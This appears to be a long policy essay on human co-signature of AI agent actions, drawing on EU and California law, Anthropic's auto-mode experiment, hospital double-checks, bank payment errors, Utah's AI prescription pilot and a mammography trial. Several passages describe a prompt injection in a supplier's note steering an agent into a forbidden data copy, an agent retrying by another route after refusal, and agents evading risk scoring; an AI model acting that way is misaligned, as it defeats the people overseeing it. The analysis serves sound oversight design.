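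An underwriter who stood to lose £180,000 would have good reason to phone the supplier. But the formula also allows a payment that no human at the company has seen, and an underwriter may know little about what the company wants. The arrangement would work even less well for prescriptions, because a patient could lose more than money.

### Rules and proposals for human approval

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act closely resembles the two-counsel rule. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July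 2026.

The duty depends on the task, so it is the same however good the system is. Two people must check one machine, and each has a veto, which is stricter than the specimen rule. The task suits human checking, at least in principle, because a person can compare two photographs without knowing how the system matched them. The rest of Article 14 requires only that people be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system, not that they approve each decision in advance.

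The two-person requirement in Article 14(5) does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may reduce protection for the people with the most to lose.

The explanatory preamble lightens the duty further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their separate verifications could be enough. A log can show that two employees confirmed a match, but not that either looked carefully at the faces. The specimen's clause (f) is meant to address this by stating what a signature means, but it too depends on honest signatories.

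The requirement does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for this class of system. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

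California considered a much broader requirement. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833 began as a declaration of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. A later version instead required state agencies that run such infrastructure to have a human monitor their AI systems in real time and approve "any plan or action" before execution. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces the bill's successive versions.

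That duty had no threshold for size or risk, so it would have covered even trivial adjustments. The drafters addressed this with exceptions. One version exempted existing automated systems that a pause would destabilise. The latest version lets an agency's oversight staff replace prior approval with periodic review whenever they judge approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. This reverses the one-way discretion in clause (d), because California's overseers could dispense with approval on their own judgement. An agency would find it easy to make that judgement when under pressure to keep a system running.

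The state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), but it stalled in the Assembly. A committee held it again on 13 August 2026, and it did not become law. McNerney had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 1011, on electricity and gas utilities. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported that it would require humans to take part in high-risk decisions, a more manageable test than "any plan or action". The Senate moved SB 1011 to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

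Experts from governments, universities and AI companies who met in Singapore in May 2026 supported a more selective approach. Nobody can approve every step of a long task, so people should decide at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help oversee it. The experts also favoured relaxing approval for agents that had proved reliable. Their approach supports a task trigger, but it lets each organisation choose its own checkpoints, and an organisation that saves money by having fewer of them may choose badly. A compulsory list like the one in clause (a) would set a minimum.

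Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice in its framework for AI agents, recommending human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of the human oversight, and the specimen does not include such audits. An auditor could pick some signed payments from the records under clause (g), ask what the co-signatory had checked, and phone the suppliers again.

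## Whether a human co-signatory catches errors

The finance manager in the invoice example stopped a forged payment by telephoning the supplier. A pairing rule depends on signatories regularly making checks like this, and experiments suggest that people who approve an AI agent's actions often don't. Their success at catching errors varies widely, however, and part of the variation comes from things that a rule or software could control.

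### The chance that both miss

A joint miss is a harmful action that both members of a pair let through. Its probability is:

P(both miss) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second checkers, respectively, miss a harmful action. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is *ab*. Two checkers who each miss one harmful action in ten would then jointly miss one in a hundred.

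The rest of the formula allows for correlated errors. The correlation, *r*, is zero when the two checkers' misses are unrelated, positive when they tend to miss the same actions, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. Multiplying *r* by the square root converts it to a covariance. If we record each checker's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two records is P(both miss) − ab, and their standard deviations are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging that definition gives the formula.

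For the two checkers who each miss 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent. At a correlation of 1 they miss the same actions, so the second checker is useless. Good checkers therefore lose much of their combined value if they share blind spots. If one of them is poor, the product *ab* is already large, so they have less combined value to lose through correlation.

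### Anthropic's experiment

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing this automated check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being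 evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check caught 937, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point.

A checker could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the check on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, in which it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The check's high detection rate therefore does not seem to come from indiscriminate refusal.

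The main limit of the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A tester who approves the deletion of a mock database loses nothing, whereas an engineer responsible for a real one has reason to read the prompt and may recognise the database's name. Testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been quicker or less careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work out of an agent that does not stop to ask.

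Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

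Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. That is sensible if a person reviews a few important changes to a system they know. The experiment did not test that kind of review, so it is not evidence for or against the advice.

### What the human added

Anthropic also reported that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the automated check allowed.

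| | Automated check caught it | Automated check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human caught it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Human missed it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On its own, the automated check missed 116 commands, or 11.0 per cent. If either the human or the automated check could have stopped a command, 110 would still have got through, or 10.4 per cent. Adding the human would therefore have caught six more commands out of more than a thousand.

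In the formula, *a* is 0.110 for the automated check and *b* is 0.864 for the human. Their product is 0.095, and the observed rate of joint misses was 0.104, which makes *r* about 0.09. This is not negligible, because with miss rates this unequal *r* cannot rise above about 0.14, the value at which the human would catch nothing that the automated check had missed. The estimate is imprecise because there were only six such catches.

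If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the automated check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, but about 100 commands would still have got through. The testers' low overall catch rate was a larger problem than the correlation between the errors. With the same correlation, a human who caught 60 per cent of dangerous commands would have cut the joint misses to about 5.8 per cent, or 61 commands.

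This calculation combines judgements that people and the automated check made separately. In a real pair, a person who knew that software had already screened an action might look less carefully.

A real user might also catch more, because they know what they asked for. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows immediately whether they meant to allow that, but the testers had no such knowledge to draw on, because the project was not theirs and they had no wishes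 of their own about it. Anthropic itself called the automated check "arguably a regression" for users who already approved every action carefully.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, and it can affect how someone answers even the first prompt of the day. Asking people for approval less often should therefore reduce fatigue but may do nothing about automation bias.

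Fatigue would explain why the testers' detection rate fell from 17 per cent to 5 per cent, but it cannot easily explain why they missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on. They may have missed some because of automation bias, and others because they were indifferent or did not understand the commands. A company that only cut the number of prompts therefore could not expect its signatories to become reliable.

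Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever instructions the file contains.

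An organisation can also misread repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust in the agent. The experts who met in Singapore wanted to relax approval for agents that had proved reliable. A long run of approvals would be weak evidence of reliability, because a signatory who approves everything leaves the same record whether or not the agent makes mistakes.

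People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these, more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment.

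Several differences probably contributed. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, data or recipient involved, whereas programmers often see a bare command. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Some out-of-bounds actions were also much easier to object to than others. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 27 refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused to let it telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, which was unrequested but hardly dangerous, this group blocked about two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions.

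Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts, and neither did better. In one, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excesses, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the excesses. In the other, participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked about 40 per cent of the excesses. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the excesses that the agent asked them about.

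Perhaps writing the rules made these participants feel already protected. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The session was also too short to produce the fatigue of a working day. Still, people who answered 10 or 11 prompts were no more vigilant than people who answered 18, which is a reason to doubt that signing less often will by itself make people more careful.

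### Steps and plans

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of prompts to approve a single action. This suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them, so it might be better to ask for fewer signatures and to ask for them on plans.

The rejection rates alone don't establish this. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and a plan with more parts gives them more to object to. Most single commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would reject few of them. Anthropic did not report how often people spot a dangerous step in a plan, which is the figure needed to evaluate a pairing rule.

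There are still good reasons to ask early. Zhu and Cai observe that an approval prompt can arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. If an agent has spent an hour preparing to move a company's records to a new system, a request to delete the old copies comes too late to usefully discuss whether to move them. A plan also gives the signatory a purpose to judge the steps against. By contrast, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs.

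The weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may depart from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor the summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The forbidden step, copying the entries, comes between the original plan and this request. The user would have approved the plan, and might well approve the request too, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

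A signature on a plan can replace signatures on the steps only if the plan fixes the details that matter and software prevents the agent from departing from them. A finance manager could sign a weekly list of payments that gives every payee, account and amount, and the bank's software could reject any payment that differed from the list. A plan to "resolve outstanding supplier accounts" would work less well because it leaves the agent to choose whom to pay. For work of that kind, the signatory should approve the plan and then sign again before any act that the rule lists as needing a signature.

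### What the signatory sees

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval screens help. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests when the screen gave a conventional short description of the action. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done reduced it to 32.5 per cent.

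The last version contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the auditor example, participants were told that the attachment came from raw invoice entries and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests with this version. The improvement over the log might be chance, since the estimated range runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The improvement from giving people the facts at all is larger and more convincing.

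Better information took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the best one. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. The best prompt did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests, the same as with the log.

The volunteers had an easier job than most signatories in one respect, because half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one bad request a month may stop reading even the most informative screen. But the differences among the screens are relevant to any signatory, and they reveal a gap in the specimen rule. Clause (f) requires co-signatories to have seen the exact act proposed, yet participants who saw only that still approved more than two in five unsafe requests.

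### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals have used co-signatories for much longer than software companies have. Many require two nurses to check a drug before one gives it to the patient, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. The nurses have similar training, so neither has to follow the work of a more capable machine, as a human co-signing for an AI agent might.

The results of double-checking by nurses are unimpressive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three associated double checks with fewer errors, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double checks affected harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check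 of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that did find fewer errors with two nurses, 2.12 per thousand doses against 2.98 with one. The second nurse prevented roughly one error in every 1,200 doses, and the original researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

The most likely explanation is that the second nurse seldom checks separately. Under the written policy at a children's hospital in Sydney, the two nurses were not supposed to share details that might influence each other. Observers watched 3,563 doses that required a double check and saw a fully independent one for only 36. For 92.5 per cent of the doses, one nurse told the other details such as the name of the drug, and the other then confirmed them. There were 72 errors per hundred doses with a double check and 71 without. These figures count departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's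 instructions or hospital policy, but not errors of timing.

At the same hospital, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check on some lower-risk drugs. The error rate was 29 per hundred doses when they asked for one and 37 when they did not. This mildly supports the Monopolies and Mergers Commission's 1976 preference for deciding case by case whether a silk needed a junior. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

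A second check can fail even when it covers the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff had made before the double check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the error. Emergencies are an especially hard test, but an agent's urgent requests may put signatories under similar pressure.

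*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of these checks, ten of which examined why nurses do or don't carry them out. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Two people may each rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. That hesitation could be worse with an AI agent, since a co-signatory who knows the agent usually outperforms them has good reason to doubt their own objection.

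Zhao and colleagues recommend concentrating double checks on higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, seems to support double-checking everything instead. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm if misused, had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units that double-checked everything. But units with no double check did not differ clearly from units that checked everything. If selective checking caused the errors, no checking should have been at least as bad. It is more likely that units that had experienced or recorded more errors differed in other ways, so the survey is weak evidence for making people sign everything.

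### Payments that several people approved

Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another approve it. In August 2020 Citigroup, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders an interest payment but accidentally sent them nearly $900 million, enough to repay the loan. Three people had approved the transaction. To keep the principal inside the bank, they needed to select three settings in the payment software, but they all believed one was enough.

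Some lenders refused to return the money, and a trial judge ruled that they could keep it. An appeal court overturned that ruling in September 2022, in a case over $504 million (Bloomberg, *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case*, 2022). A fourth approver with the same understanding of the software would have made no difference. The approvers' errors were correlated because they all read the same screen the same way, and nobody had a separate source that would have revealed the mistake.

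Citigroup had another failure in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, relays the Financial Times's account that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. Citigroup did not confirm the amount. It said that a payment of that size could not have left the bank, and that its other controls would have stopped it.

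The third employee caught the error because they were looking at balances, whereas the official who missed it was looking at the transaction. The bank could still reverse the error 90 minutes later because the money had moved only between its own ledgers, but a hospital that discovers an overdose that late may not be able to reverse it. Checking for an amount like $81 trillion is also a poor use of human attention, since a simple software limit could reject it every time.

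### Changes to the specimen rule

The specimen's requirement that signatories confirm essential facts from a source other than the agent would have helped in several of these cases, but it relies too much on their diligence. A better procedure would hide the agent's answer until the signatory had found their own. To approve a supplier's new bank account, the finance manager would phone the supplier and type in the account number, and the software would compare it with the agent's. A manager who had not made the call would have no number to enter. Radiologists use a similar safeguard when two of them read the same mammogram separately.

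This is too slow to do for every payment. It suits a short list of acts where an outside source exists and a mistake would be serious or irreversible. The signatory should also see the principal's original instructions and a record of where the material came from, compiled by software that does not rely on the agent's own account. Without that record, the user in the auditor example has no practical way to find out what is in the file.

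A refusal also has to be effective. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Clause (b) of the specimen prevents an agent from passing an act to another system, but not from trying another route itself. The clause should extend a refusal to the intended result, so that an agent refused permission to pay a supplier cannot send that supplier a gift card instead.

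Finally, an organisation can measure its signatories' miss rate instead of assuming it. It could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and count how many its own staff approve during their ordinary work. These tests would also give signatories a reason to expect bad requests, which might otherwise be too rare for anyone to look for. If a signatory approves most of the imitations, their signature on a real request offers very little protection, and the organisation should change what that person sees, reduce their workload or find someone else.

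## When the second signatory can be dropped

The co-signatory can eventually be dropped for some acts, either because the agent has become reliable or because the signature never did much good. The Singapore experts advise relaxing approval for reliable agents but don't settle how an agent proves its reliability. The Bars never had to settle this, because repeal left the choice to clients and silks, and nobody had to show that a silk alone was as good as a silk with a junior.

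Doctors and aviation regulators have recently tried to define more exactly when a second person can be dropped. Utah is making an AI system's independence depend on its record with physicians. A Swedish trial used software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. European aviation researchers did not find enough evidence that one pilot is as safe as two during part of a flight.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

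In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system also looks up their prescription history, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

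The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

- In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription.
- In phase two, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
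- In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The company also analyses the cases passed to physicians every quarter, and the system's overall performance every year.

Only phase one is a pairing rule. Reviewing a renewal afterwards can still help, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can call the patient, who may have taken only one of the ninety wrong tablets. A next-day review would not help with the forged £180,000 invoice, because the money would be gone. A pharmacist is also involved in every phase, can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and may refer it to one of the company's physicians.

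Accounts of the pilot differ on when phase one ends. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Under the signed agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients, across all drugs, and phase two covers the next 1,000. The state has since moved closer to the magazine's version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves.

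The change is an improvement. Under the original threshold, the system could have been allowed to renew blood thinners without a second signatory after handling 250 patients with high blood pressure, even though it had hardly ever handled blood thinners.

### What the physicians agreed with

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent.

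The same results also give a higher figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed.

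The 91 per cent figure is more useful. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, they might have found some that should have waited.

Both figures also measure agreement, not safety. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the physician would both miss it, much as Citigroup's three approvers all misread the same payment screen. Approval fatigue could also raise the physicians' agreement rate and so end their review sooner.

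Utah has taken some of this into account. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible because doctors differ on whether a patient needs another blood test. The best way to make it would be to give a random sample of cases to two physicians who work separately and do not see the AI's recommendation. The May results came from a small sample reviewed by physicians who worked for Doctronic, but the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

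The AI passed 28 per cent of cases on to a physician. Physicians agreed that 69 per cent of these cases needed a human and called the other 31 per cent overly cautious, so about 9 per cent of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. Too much caution is a good fault in a new system, but Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would make it less cautious than the system whose record the physicians had reviewed.

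### The licensing board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision even when it looks like paperwork, because the physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it conflicts with anything new (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A patient whose prescription keeps renewing might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

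The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which a pharmacy could receive the prescription before any physician had seen it.

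The same difficulty affects the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on medical records, issued in May. The AI has access to the patient's filled prescriptions, but it may not have laboratory results, hospital notes or a recent diagnosis. The memorandum concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly deals with, but it recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or speak to a physician, and let them decline.

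Part of the justification is that many ordinary renewals are made with no better information. Clinicians covering for a colleague often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. Requiring full records would also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 per cent of the state's adults. These points are reasonable, but the memorandum also relies on the physician's review in phase one. That review will soon end, so it is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard that would have to replace it.

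Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had more success with individual drugs. They raised concerns about flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and about blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the memorandum proposes that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and refer any worrying answer to a physician. It also proposes regular physician visits and a current laboratory result on file.

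These proposals decide drug by drug whether the second signatory can be dropped, regardless of the system's overall record, and they are closer to the task trigger in the specimen rule. A system might renew thousands of prescriptions for allergy tablets without error and still not have shown that it can handle a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

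### What a clean record shows

About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. Cases where physicians disagreed with the AI carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If a group of drugs reaches its 250 prescriptions with no serious error, how much would that show?

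Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in one renewal. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

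p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 renewals without a serious error, it puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 3/250, or about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could be far lower. But a system with a rate of 1.2 per cent would make about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, and it would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing the first 250 without any.

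| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Serious errors per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The second row corresponds to a clean record through the original first two phases, counting one renewal per patient. Where one error in 10,000 would be too many, a track record alone cannot justify dropping the signatory, because physicians would first have to review 30,000 renewals of each drug (last row), and nobody would have them do that.

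The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If the reviewer notices only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). For a physician who caught half the serious errors, the limit after 250 clean cases would be 2.4 per cent. At the 13.6 per cent detection rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would be nearly 9 per cent. Physicians reviewing prescriptions may well do much better, but nobody can interpret the clean record without knowing their detection rate.

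A mixed record is even weaker evidence about its rarer cases. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the serious error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26 per cent despite a clean result. (I used the exact formula here because the shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) This is the statistical argument for Utah's switch to separate groups, and the same problem arises within a group if one drug accounts for most of the prescriptions.

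Problems would be slow to emerge in phase three. If there were 1,000 renewals a month and two contained a serious error, physicians who sampled 5 per cent would find one such error every ten months on average, after about twenty had occurred. Patients and pharmacists might report some sooner, but a patient who gets worse slowly on an outdated dose may never connect the decline to the dose.

Utah has no comparison group, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the AI is worse than the physicians it might replace. Physicians' error rate on routine renewals might also be above 1 per cent, and patients can come to harm if they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. In phase two the state could randomly send some renewals straight to the pharmacy and others to a physician first, then compare the patients' outcomes.

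### One radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and most second readings find nothing to correct because most women screened do not have cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify the women for whom a second reading was most worthwhile.

Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

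This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. To find out whether it missed more cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these grow quickly between screenings, while others were visible on the original mammogram and the radiologists missed them. The trial's final results, in *The Lancet*, in 2026, were:

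| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that screening found. In the AI-supported group, screening found 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338/420, or 80.5 per cent. Specificity is the proportion of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests. It was the same in both groups, so the radiologists did not find more cancers simply by recalling many more healthy women.

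The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The control group had 93, which was 11 more than the AI-supported group, and the estimated range for the AI-supported rate ran from 35 per cent below the control rate to 18 per cent above it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20 per cent above as "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, so the result passed narrowly. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so interval cancers are the better test of whether dropping the second reader was safe.

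This is much stronger evidence than 250 clean cases, because the trial was large, had a comparison group and followed the women long enough for missed cancers to appear. But it supports removing a radiologist only as part of the whole arrangement, because the remaining radiologist had help from the AI that the control group lacked. A human also still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the software could have read the low-scoring ones alone.

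A company could copy this design for its AI agents. Separate software would score the risk of each proposed act, and the riskiest acts would need two human signatures instead of one, or one instead of none. Unlike a fixed list of acts or an agent's overall record, this would direct attention to the cases that need it.

The main obstacle is that a payment, unlike a tumour, may be deliberately disguised to look harmless. Someone who forges invoices will learn which features attract a second signature and remove them, and an agent could do the same to avoid review. Utah had a related problem when outside testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's system that a deceptive user might exploit, although officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A scoring system for payments would therefore also need random human checks of low-scoring payments, so that nobody could be sure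 of avoiding review. Like the record that signatories see, the score should not rely on the agent's own account.

The other difficulty is getting feedback on missed errors. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because patients eventually developed symptoms and doctors recorded the diagnosis, but a company may never learn that an agent leaked a confidential file. Unless it can discover the errors that everyone missed, it cannot tell whether its low-risk category is in fact low-risk.

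### One pilot in the cruise

Airliners have at least two pilots at the controls for most of a flight. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, with both at the controls for take-off and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and its main attraction is that long flights could carry fewer pilots.

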